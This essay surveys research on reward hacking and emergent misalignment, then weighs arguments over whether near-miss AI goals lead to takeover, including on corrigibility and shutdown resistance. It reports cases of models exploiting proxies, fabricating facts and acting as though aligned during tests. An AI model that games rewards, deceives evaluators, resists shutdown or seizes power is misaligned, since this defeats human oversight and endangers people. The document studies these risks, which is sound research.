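The size of the decline varies widely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models that were trained with rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers, and then given a different set of questions. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the same kind of training led the gold score to fall 22 points from its peak.

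The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) did worse. After training on a flawed reward, its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how much they sounded like a confident lawyer rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy dropped early in training, to 50%, 44% and 33% on a smaller test set at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476.

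In other experiments, the true score stops improving. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models from three families against proxies matched for accuracy and judged the results with two gold reward models. The gold score levelled off, while between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score reflected no real improvement in quality.

A flat average can hide a serious fault, though. One of Wang and colleagues' proxies rewarded confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it made up facts about things that don't exist. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it dodged 67% to 98% of factual questions. The two proxies were equally accurate, so a developer who knew only their accuracy couldn't have predicted which fault each would produce.

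Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always lower the true score, because some errors don't change how answers are ranked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four ways the true score can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

These results give some idea of how learned goals differ from the intended ones. The learned scorers overvalued things that often accompany a good answer, such as confident detail and signs of effort. They didn't leave out truth or helpfulness, as a person writing a list might, and their errors weren't random. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to overrate apologies, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that if longer answers are always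 better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote flawed rewards by hand, which lets us compare different kinds of error. Their four simulated tasks were controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each of nine flawed rewards and measured the true reward, mainly across neural networks of increasing size. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

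In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, since most cars were already on the highway, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stranded.

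| What is wrong with the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right considerations, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different considerations, including one left out | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, applied to too small an area | 1 | 1 |

This is roughly what Grace would predict, because the wrong weights mostly did little harm and the other flaws mostly did more. But the contrast is weaker than it looks in the table. In Riverraid, a reward with the wrong weights also lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues increased the agent's training time instead of the size of its network.

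Five out of nine is also weak evidence about how often errors do harm in general. The researchers were studying how rewards go wrong and chose the flaws themselves, so the nine rewards weren't a random sample of the errors developers make. Even if they had been, the true share of harmful errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

A fall in true reward can also be much less serious than ruin. In the diabetes task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. That patient does lose out, but many people would prefer the safer treatment. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a sizeable fraction of flawed rewards cause some loss under stronger optimisation, which is a much weaker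 claim than the sizeable-fraction reading of fragility.

### Small changes in training, large changes in behaviour

In the cases so far, the flaw was in the reward. A developer can also change a model's goals by accident while training it on a narrow task, and the model's behaviour can then change well beyond that task.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. As a control, they changed the requests in the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure,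 so the first model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code unasked.

Risky financial advice can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on such advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model cut the misaligned rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and raised the honesty score above its original level.

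These results do not seem to come from a few unlucky training runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad change, and found no strong case of this. They also found that the model gave much worse answers to some questions than to others, and they could partly predict which ones from its internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning.

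In emergent misalignment, as with the flipped sign at OpenAI, a small change in training led to a large change in goals. This doesn't show that a near-miss goal is ruinous, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time doesn't have a near-miss goal by most measures. If we measure closeness by the amount of training data that differs, these are small changes with serious results, which is the kind of evidence required to support the existential reading. But the researchers picked data they expected to be harmful, so we can't infer from the rates how often an ordinary mistake in training would have such broad effects.

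Some much larger training errors have less effect. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to the gold model's choices, which changed about a third of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold score still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way. Random mistakes partly cancel out when there are enough of them, whereas thousands of examples of bad advice all push the model in the same direction. Anyone forecasting the effect of training errors therefore has to consider their direction as well as their number.

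### Classifiers that fail on some inputs

An image classifier can correctly label a photograph of a cat, then mislabel it after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. In a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith points out that classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data, because they don't have to get every case right. Such a classifier fails on some inputs, but not on almost all of them.

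How often a network is fooled depends on who chooses its inputs. For almost any photograph, an attacker who can study the network can find a tiny change that fools it, but a random change of the same size rarely does. A phone that sorts holiday pictures will hardly ever meet one of these adversarial examples. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong goal is more like the attacker, because its search can lead it to cases where the goal is wrong. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right would leave a world with roughly no value, but the comparison gives him hope for AIs that don't search in this way.

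The reward experiments cover only a small part of the range between the phone and that optimiser. Picking the best of 60,000 answers takes about 16 bits of selection, or 16 successive halvings of the options, while picking one setting of a railway junction with 300 switches takes 300 bits. The systems in these experiments wrote answers, controlled simulated cars or played a game, and no present system optimises the whole world without restraint. Most of the losses were mild, and even the legal model's 43-point drop is far short of a loss of almost everything of value.

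But stronger systems may fail in ways these experiments couldn't reveal. Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

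## Differences between people as a test of the strong reading

People already have slightly different values, so we can test the almost-all reading without waiting for a powerful AI. Your values and your neighbour's probably agree on most things and differ on a few. If almost every small departure from your values is ruinous under strong optimisation, your neighbour's ideal future should be nearly worthless to you.

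Carlsmith works through this thought in *An even deeper atheism*. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. If an agent optimises the future extremely hard for values slightly different from yours, the result is almost always nearly worthless by your values.
2. Everyone else's values differ at least slightly from yours, and still would after reflection.
3. So almost anyone else's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you.
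4. Somebody or something will optimise the future that hard.
5. So the future will almost certainly be nearly worthless to you unless you control it.

By the same reasoning, you couldn't trust next year's version of yourself with the future either, because a book, a documentary, falling in love or even indigestion might change your values a little.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people, given total control, would do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. But extremal Goodhart, as he states it, covers any kind of difference. Anyone who relies on it to distrust AIs has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

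The existential reading doesn't imply that your neighbour's values would be ruinous. If only some small departures are ruinous, your neighbour's may be one of the harmless ones. An AI whose goal had its sign flipped would still be a disaster even if every person's ideal future were splendid. The almost-all reading implies that your neighbour's values would be ruinous only if we assume that the differences between people are typical small departures. Even if 99.9% of small departures are ruinous, every difference between people could belong to the other 0.1%.

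### From ordinary cases to extreme ones

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains how people can agree about nearly everything they meet and still want very different futures. In his first example, Scandinavian countries are the happiest if you ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries if you ask how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries if you ask how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and all three definitions give the same answer in these cases. Two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things by it.

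Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Under almost every moral system, you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He suggests that at the extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's train map. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map.

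This low rate of disagreement on familiar cases offers little protection against a strong search. But each of Alexander's examples is a theory that takes one principle to its limit, and few people are that single-minded. He says that his own morality is something like following all the lines at once, and that both destinations repel him. In a LessWrong reply to Carlsmith, one reader suggested that people's theories mostly rationalise shared gut reactions, and that a person with great power would revise their theory before acting against those reactions. If so, comparing theories overstates how far people diverge.

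Carlsmith gives examples closer to real people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think alike and even read the same blogs, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would aim for universal bliss and a negative utilitarian for an empty universe. The empty universe would be worthless to the classical utilitarian, but the negative utilitarian would have no objection to universal bliss, because it contains no suffering.

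Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept experience machines, or the same bliss repeated forever. *Value is Fragile* implies that if they still held these views after reflection, they would be about as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines himself, but he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth much more than one full of paperclips.

These friends leave out a value, as the minds in Yudkowsky's thought experiments do. A better example of a slight distortion is two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. How much each would lose in a future built around the other's ideal depends on how quickly an experience loses value with distance from their own. Suppose an experience has $n$ features, the two ideals differ by 0.1 on each, and an experience at distance $d$ from your ideal is worth $e^{-d^2}$ to you. With 10 features, the other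 hedonist's favourite experience is worth 90% as much to you as your own. With 100 it is worth 37%, and with 1,000 less than 0.01%. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some people accept that other people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Another LessWrong reader wrote that giving a slice of the future to an average person's values, even after reflection, was worth about as much as giving it to a paperclip maximiser, "i.e. zero".

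This view is consistent, but someone who holds it can't cite the fragility of value as a reason to prefer a future that strangers control to one that a misaligned AI controls. They also have to give up the idea of a single true value function for human beings, because on this view an AI with exactly your values would be a disaster for everyone else.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if you aren't sure whether values converge, you should act mostly as if they do, rather than seize as much power as you can. Suppose that nobody's values converge and you have a billionth of all power. They estimate that even increasing your power a hundredfold would gain you only about a millionth of the value of a future you controlled completely. Now suppose instead that many people, AIs and aliens would reach the same values on reflection, and that the future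 is on course to be a tenth as good as it could be. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then gain just as much, and they think a lifetime of work could do better than that.

Most people find the conclusion absurd, but it's unclear how much weight that reaction deserves. One LessWrong reader argued that if the conclusion were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, since it fills the world with people who don't share your values. Yet a world of 8 billion people is probably better for you than one of 800 million. Another reader replied that this tests the conclusion only in ordinary life, where nobody can rearrange galaxies. That seems right, because our experience that other people's goals are tolerable comes from a world in which nobody can pursue them to the limit.

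### Enough galaxies to go round

Perhaps people are safe for each other because their wants are limited. A LessWrong reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Each person there is as indifferent to the others as a paperclip maximiser, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone.

The 20 billion galaxies within reach come to 2.5 for each of the 8 billion people alive. Suppose you regard everyone else's use of a galaxy as worthless. The share of the possible value that you get is then:

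| How you value galaxies | Someone else controls them all | You and one other person get half each | 8 billion people get equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 0% | 50% | One part in 8 billion |
| One is enough | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Having limited wants helps a great deal if you have a share of the resources, but to get a share you need whoever is in control to care about you at least a little. One reader thought this was the best hope, because if one person's values include another's getting what they want, the two sets of values don't diverge even at the extremes. Whether a little care is enough depends on how returns diminish. If someone gives a weight of 99% to their own projects and 1% to yours, and both have logarithmic returns, you get 1% of everything, or 200 million galaxies. If both have linear returns and use resources equally efficiently, you get nothing.

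Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that wealth will satisfy people. As people get richer, they spend more on whatever they tire of most slowly, which could be a collection of galaxies or shrines to themselves. Suppose someone maximises $\ln c + s/1{,}000{,}000$, where $c$ is their spending on comfort and $s$ is their spending on shrines. With a thousand units of resources they build no shrines, but with 20 billion they spend a million on comfort and the other 99.995% on shrines. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more generous today. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes earn.

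Carlsmith adds that if limited wants make people safe, developers could try to give AIs limited wants too. The explanation for why neighbours are safe would then also apply to near-miss AIs.

### Bargaining

People who want different things can also trade. If a great future is a narrow target, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most likely way to reach one. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the small group, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups' goals. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

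People with similar values may gain the least from trade. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. The two hedonists are in Annie and Bob's position if each wants every galaxy for a slightly different pleasure. If they split the galaxies equally, each keeps half the value, which is far from ruin, but with a thousand such groups, each would keep only a thousandth.

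Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals, Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. On views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, even a few threats that are carried out could remove most of the future's value. And if only a few people hold power, the bargaining may include nobody who shares your values.

### Keeping anyone from optimising that hard

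The argument also assumes that somebody will optimise the future without limit. Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from picturing any agent as a dictator over everything. People have never shared a single value function, but because of laws, rivals, and checks and balances, we rarely have to find out what others would do with absolute power.

This answer makes differences in values less dangerous without making anyone's ideal future better. Carlsmith warns that it offers little comfort about AI, because AI might upset the balance of power. Having many powerful AIs instead of one wouldn't be enough to prevent a bad outcome. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they may compromise on a universe filled with all three. People with good values would need at least enough power to protect themselves.

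### Whether reflection brings people together

If people would come to share values after enough reflection, the argument fails even if value is extremely fragile, because no differences would remain to do damage. Some of Yudkowsky's writing on ethics suggests that he expects a good deal of agreement. A LessWrong reader quotes him as writing that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with you if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being one. Readers disagreed about how much convergence Yudkowsky expects.

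Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also sees a tension between convergence and the usual case for distrusting AIs. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that reflects on its values could settle on any of a vast number of consistent sets of values. Soares adds that the first such AIs will have many conflicting impulses, and that their final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve them. Both descriptions seem to fit people too.

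Moorhouse and MacAskill make a longer case against convergence. People today agree on the importance of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may not last. *No Easy Eutopia* explains that the main theories of wellbeing give similar advice now, but would disagree about beings that advanced technology could create, such as beings in constant bliss with no knowledge or friendships, or beings who get everything they want but feel little pleasure. People also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they do more.

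They then consider whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find them so strange that they prefer not to learn them or act on them. If there aren't, it's hard to see why everyone's reflection would end in the same place. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

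Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt that humans would converge with each other while AIs and aliens ended up with different values. If better arguments or the nature of experience led people to the same values, they would probably lead other minds to them too. So it is difficult to exempt people from the argument by appealing to convergence without also exempting many AIs.

But they are asking whether people would agree closely enough to get more than half the value of the best feasible future. Much looser agreement might be enough to avoid a nearly worthless future. After working through these arguments about convergence and trade, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. A future with a tenth of the best possible value could still be wonderful by ordinary standards.

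### Whether people differ in milder ways than AIs

The remaining reply is that people's values differ in gentler ways than an AI's would differ from ours. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they grow up in overlapping cultures, while an AI's errors come from its training. Carlsmith accepts that these similarities are real but says nobody has shown they are enough to support the reply.

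In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about one in eight philosophers accepted the experience machine or leaned that way, so some people do seem to lack a value that Yudkowsky considers critical. (Choosing the machine for yourself is less drastic than choosing it for everyone, and some of them might change their minds.) But a large majority were against it. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the machine, differences between people, at least on this question, seem to be ruinous in a sizeable fraction of cases rather than in almost all of them.

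Someone could consistently believe that few differences between people are ruinous but nearly all errors from AI training are. That belief needs evidence about which errors training makes and how often. Extremal Goodhart can't provide this evidence by itself, because the general argument applies to people too. Carlsmith suggests that if slightly different people would create good futures for each other, this may help us tell which slightly different AIs would too. An AI that learned its values from human writing might differ from you mostly in the ways other people do, or it might have faults that no person has.

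## Which reading the arguments for catastrophe need

Someone can argue that AI is dangerous without believing that almost every small departure is ruinous. The existential reading, on which some small departures are ruinous, is enough to show that developers can't guarantee an AI's safety. Showing that catastrophe is nearly certain takes much more.

### Four arguments

The least demanding argument is about guarantees:

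1. At least one ruinous goal would pass every test the developers can run.
2. If a ruinous goal would pass, passing doesn't guarantee safety.
3. So the developers can't guarantee that their AI is safe.

This argument needs only the existential reading, applied to goals that pass the tests, which the existence theorems prove under their assumptions. But its conclusion, that safety isn't guaranteed, is weak. People fly even though no airline can guarantee a safe landing. To conclude that nobody should build the AI, we would have to add the premise that nobody should build one without a guarantee. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. He has written that he asks only for good reason to believe that a useful AI won't kill literally everyone, not for provable alignment or an exact match to human values.

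The expected-loss argument uses a probability:

1. Building the AI leads to ruin with probability $p$, and otherwise to success.
2. Ruin would be $L$ times as bad as success would be good.
3. So building it is worse than not building it whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If ruin is 99 times as bad as success is good, the threshold for $p$ is 1%. This argument needs the sizeable-fraction reading, and it gives a way to choose $\delta$, the smallest share of ruinous departures that is too large to ignore. But $p$ depends on more than the share of departures that are ruinous. If 30% of a project's near misses would be ruinous under unlimited optimisation, but the AI has only a 10% chance of ever optimising that hard, $p$ is 3%.

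*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, uses this argument against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus thinks a superintelligent AI might defeat humanity but wouldn't inevitably do so. The round-up replies that a large chance of defeat is reason enough not to build one. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, similarly says that you wouldn't let your family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

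MacAskill has put the risk at 1–10%, which would be alarming for a flight, yet he rejects the book's call for a global halt. He wants governments to be able to slow AI down, but he thinks a halt is very unlikely and could do harm if governments handled it badly, for example by letting trailing developers catch up. So people can agree on $p$ and still disagree about what to do, because the alternative to building an AI now may be that somebody else builds one later.

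Even a small probability can be enough if there are many attempts:

1. Each new system, or each major revision, has a small probability $p$ of getting a ruinous goal.
2. One ruinous system is enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. People will build many systems.
4. So a catastrophe will probably happen eventually.

With $n$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one ruinous system is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

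If $p$ is 2.5%, as at the railway junction, the chance of catastrophe over 50 attempts is 72%. If $p$ were one in a trillion, that chance would be only one in 20 billion, so the existential reading isn't enough here. But the share of ruinous goals can be much smaller than the expected-loss argument requires for a single system.

The 72% figure also assumes that the systems' risks are independent. If all 50 systems come from the same training method, they may all be safe or all be ruinous, in which case the chance of catastrophe stays at 2.5%. If developers learn enough from each revision to halve the risk in the next, the total chance of catastrophe stays below 5%, however many revisions they make.

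One bad system might not be enough for a catastrophe either. Some people think attack will be easier than defence, so they expect somebody will eventually build an AI that conquers the world unless a benevolent AI rules it or governments enforce limits. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that nobody has adequately defended this view. He expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the other copies to help deal with them.

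The most ambitious argument says that catastrophe is the near-certain default:

1. Present methods will give a superintelligent AI a goal that isn't exactly right.
2. Almost all the goals that present methods produce are ruinous under unlimited optimisation.
3. The AI will be able to optimise without limit, and will do so.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with present methods, catastrophe is nearly certain.

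If the resulting goals are near misses, the claim that they would be ruinous is the almost-all reading, which says that almost all small errors are ruinous, weighted by how likely training is to produce them. The other two premises also have to be nearly certain. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 73% chance. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 98% confidence in each premise, given the ones before it.

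### The argument of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the near-certainty argument. As *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, the thesis is that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title omits the condition about current techniques, but *I enjoyed most of IABIED* notes that the text often includes a caveat of this kind. The caveat restricts the relevant distribution to the goals that today's methods produce. Without it, the claim would also cover AIs built by methods that nobody has invented yet.

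Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that the result depends on how easily developers can find and fix faults. They write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, they would say only that everyone dies if any fool builds it. But they expect some to stay hidden, and they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but it produced people who use contraception. An AI's goals might likewise match the intended ones during training but differ from them once the AI has new options.

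Carlsmith reconstructs the book's core argument in four steps:

1. Anything like current training will give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high rewards.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is basically worthless to humans.
3. A superintelligent AI with these drives could take over the world and optimise hard for what it wants.
4. So if people build one, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to humans.

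He sees this as a special case of an older argument, which covers any motivations that aren't "exactly right", not just strange drives. The older argument makes a much stronger claim about fragility. The book's argument requires only that alien tangles of drives are ruinous, but the older one requires that every goal with any flaw is ruinous. A single slightly flawed but harmless goal would therefore refute it as stated.

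The book probably doesn't need the general version. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current technology is too poor to produce "that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but forgets music and freedom. He instead expects an AI whose goal is roughly right on the training cases but has its maximum somewhere very different.

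Yudkowsky is describing a far miss if we compare lists of values, but a near miss if we measure the disagreement rate on the training cases, much like the goals that pass the tests in the existence theorems. His argument therefore still needs almost all the goals that current training would produce to be ruinous. The three omissions in *Value is Fragile* do little to support this, because he no longer expects AIs to come that close.

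*More Reactions* restates the book's case more broadly, as the claim that for any specified target, with enough optimisation power, the best solution is very unlikely to involve humans. This is plausible for targets chosen without regard to people, but less plausible for a goal nearly the same as ours, since most of what we value involves people. Because the restatement is about goals in general, the case for catastrophe also needs the claim that training will produce goals of the first kind.

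Carlsmith isn't sure that the drives will be so strange. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes it more likely that these concepts will shape their motives. Evolution couldn't give early humans a motive to maximize reproductive fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. He also says that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence of alien motives should count good behaviour as evidence against them. Still, he finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, and most of his essay is about what would follow if they do.

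### A small target and an aimed shot

MacAskill objects to arguments about what most goals are like. He says that if he fired a gun in a random direction he would probably miss the target, but you can't infer much from that about whether he'll hit it when he aims. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, agrees that the size of the space of goals isn't a good argument on its own. But he replies that the argument also includes a second claim, that developers' efforts to steer AIs towards good goals are weak.

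Suppose a target covers one degree of the horizon. A marksman would have to be hardly aiming at all to miss it 99% of the time. If his errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of a degree, he hits it 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, he hits it 8% of the time. His hit rate falls to 1% only when the standard deviation reaches about 40 degrees. Someone who fires in a random direction hits the target once in 360 shots.

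This helps MacAskill if there's only one thing to get right. But suppose an AI's goal has 100 features, each a separate target that must be hit. Even the good marksman will hit all 100 only about 1% of the time, if his errors are independent. So failure can be nearly certain even with good aim, if the goal has many features and an error in any one of them is fatal. Whether one such error is fatal is the original question about fragility, so this example can't answer it.

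MacAskill thinks developers can aim much better than evolution could. Developers will deliberately train AIs to behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not directed at producing creatures that would maximise their reproductive fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can watch an AI in many environments, including some chosen to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in finer detail, partly inspect its internals, and train it away from a general desire for power.

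Harms accepts that careful training could make an AI somewhat robust, but he doubts that developers will be careful enough. He wants them to choose a simple goal they understand well, train the AI to pursue it in deliberately hostile environments, then test the AI in difficult new ones and start again from scratch if it fails. He predicts that the company that builds the first AI with human-level general abilities won't make this kind of robustness a priority. Much of the difference between pessimists like him and people like MacAskill is, by his own account, in how incompetent they expect people to be, and facts about human values can't settle that.

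Bensinger's reply is about the errors that remain after developers have tried to fix them. MacAskill had described current AIs as imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically so. Bensinger answers that the main problem is getting AIs to do roughly what we want in cases nobody anticipated, not the imperfection itself. Such cases keep arising because more capable AIs keep finding new options. He thinks companies mostly patch symptoms, citing safeguards that failed when users switched to Portuguese. He predicts that however hard developers train for robustness, they won't achieve it in every respect that matters.

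This resembles the problem of the hundred targets. If many things have to work and each has even a modest chance of failing, at least one will probably fail. But Bensinger's prediction implies near-certain catastrophe only if there are many respects that matter and developers can't correct the failures in time. Someone who thinks most errors would make the future only somewhat worse would expect just as many failures but far fewer disasters.

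### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right would be ruinous, but he exempts goals that give non-trivial weight to something that is exactly right. (In the earlier crystals example, such a weight secured anything from none to all of the resources, depending on costs and returns.) He also accepts that current methods probably won't produce goals that are exactly right.

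Carlsmith concludes that developers shouldn't use these methods to build a sovereign AI, which would optimise the future without accepting correction. He thinks they should build AIs that are corrigible in a broad sense, meaning that the AIs follow instructions and don't escape, take over or resist shutdown. He thinks this aim leaves much more room for error. Carlsmith was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published the essay.

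His reason is that an AI can apply its values to actions instead of outcomes. A person with a strict rule against lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies next week. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions in this way shuts down when told to, although it can't follow any instructions afterwards. An AI that tried to maximise the total number of instructions it followed would have a reason to resist shutdown.

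A rule of this kind works as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible. Carlsmith expects slightly wrong concepts to do less damage in a filter than as the target of a search, because there is less pressure to find the extreme cases where they go wrong.

He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that gives the same answers as honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. If the honest AI refuses to seize power because doing so would involve lying, the schmonest one may refuse too. That depends only on whether the two concepts agree in the situations where the AI could seize power. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether a strange hypothetical counts as a lie and still both be trustworthy.

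He adds that even if an AI did search for the most schmonest action possible, that action might be odd without being an attempt to take over the world. An AI that optimises for a long-term outcome is more worrying because power is useful for bringing about almost any outcome.

Carlsmith distinguishes the fragility of value from the fragility of corrigibility. The second thesis is that if a set of decision rules makes an advanced AI behave corrigibly in new situations, a slightly different set that behaves identically in training and testing would probably lead it to seize power. He says he hasn't seen a developed argument for this. One bad set that passes the tests wouldn't establish the thesis, which is about what a slightly different set would probably do.

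### How corrigibility could fail

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than a sovereign one, but they think the attempt to build a corrigible AI is doomed too. Yudkowsky has described a corrigible AI as one that doesn't want exactly what we want but "somehow fails to kill us and take over the galaxies".

People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over the next ten years, while obeying rules that make those results harder to achieve. An AI told not to lie might find a way to seize power without technically lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because the AI switches to the closest harmful plan that its rules don't forbid.

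Suppose one in a million of the plans that an AI's rules allow is harmful. If harmful plans make no more money than others, the AI will choose one about one time in a million. But if they make the most money, an AI that compares a million random allowed plans will choose a harmful one 63% of the time. Its search for money leads it to the gaps in the rules, even though it isn't maximising the rules themselves. Carlsmith's filter therefore tolerates errors well only when breaking the rules wouldn't help much with the task, or when the AI has few ways to break them.

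The rules also need the right weight. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when the gain is large enough, while one that gives it too much may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of a violation. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so developers would have to find a weight between these extremes. A rule could also stop working as the AI learns more about the world, because the concepts in the rule may no longer apply in the same way.

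*Foom and Doom 2* raises the problem that an AI's preferences about its own actions may not pass to its successors. An AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that also wants more human lives, since this helps to bring them about. An AI that merely refuses to commit murder itself has no such automatic reason to build a successor that also refuses, so without some extra mechanism it could obey its rules perfectly and still build a successor that lacks them.

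Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligent AI to face radically new situations constantly, whereas today's AIs face them only occasionally. Carlsmith thinks the gap could be smaller, because developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work.

Bensinger doubts that gradual progress helps much. He imagines someone who says their general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers, and tests run before then may not show what he will do afterward. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that most generals who pass them would stage a coup.

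These objections show several ways a slightly wrong set of rules could fail, so corrigibility is probably fragile to some small errors. It is still unclear whether it is fragile to almost all the errors that training makes. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well machine learning already copes with new inputs, but he is very worried about AIs that behave well in tests to mislead their developers. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power if they are smarter than humans and have alien drives.

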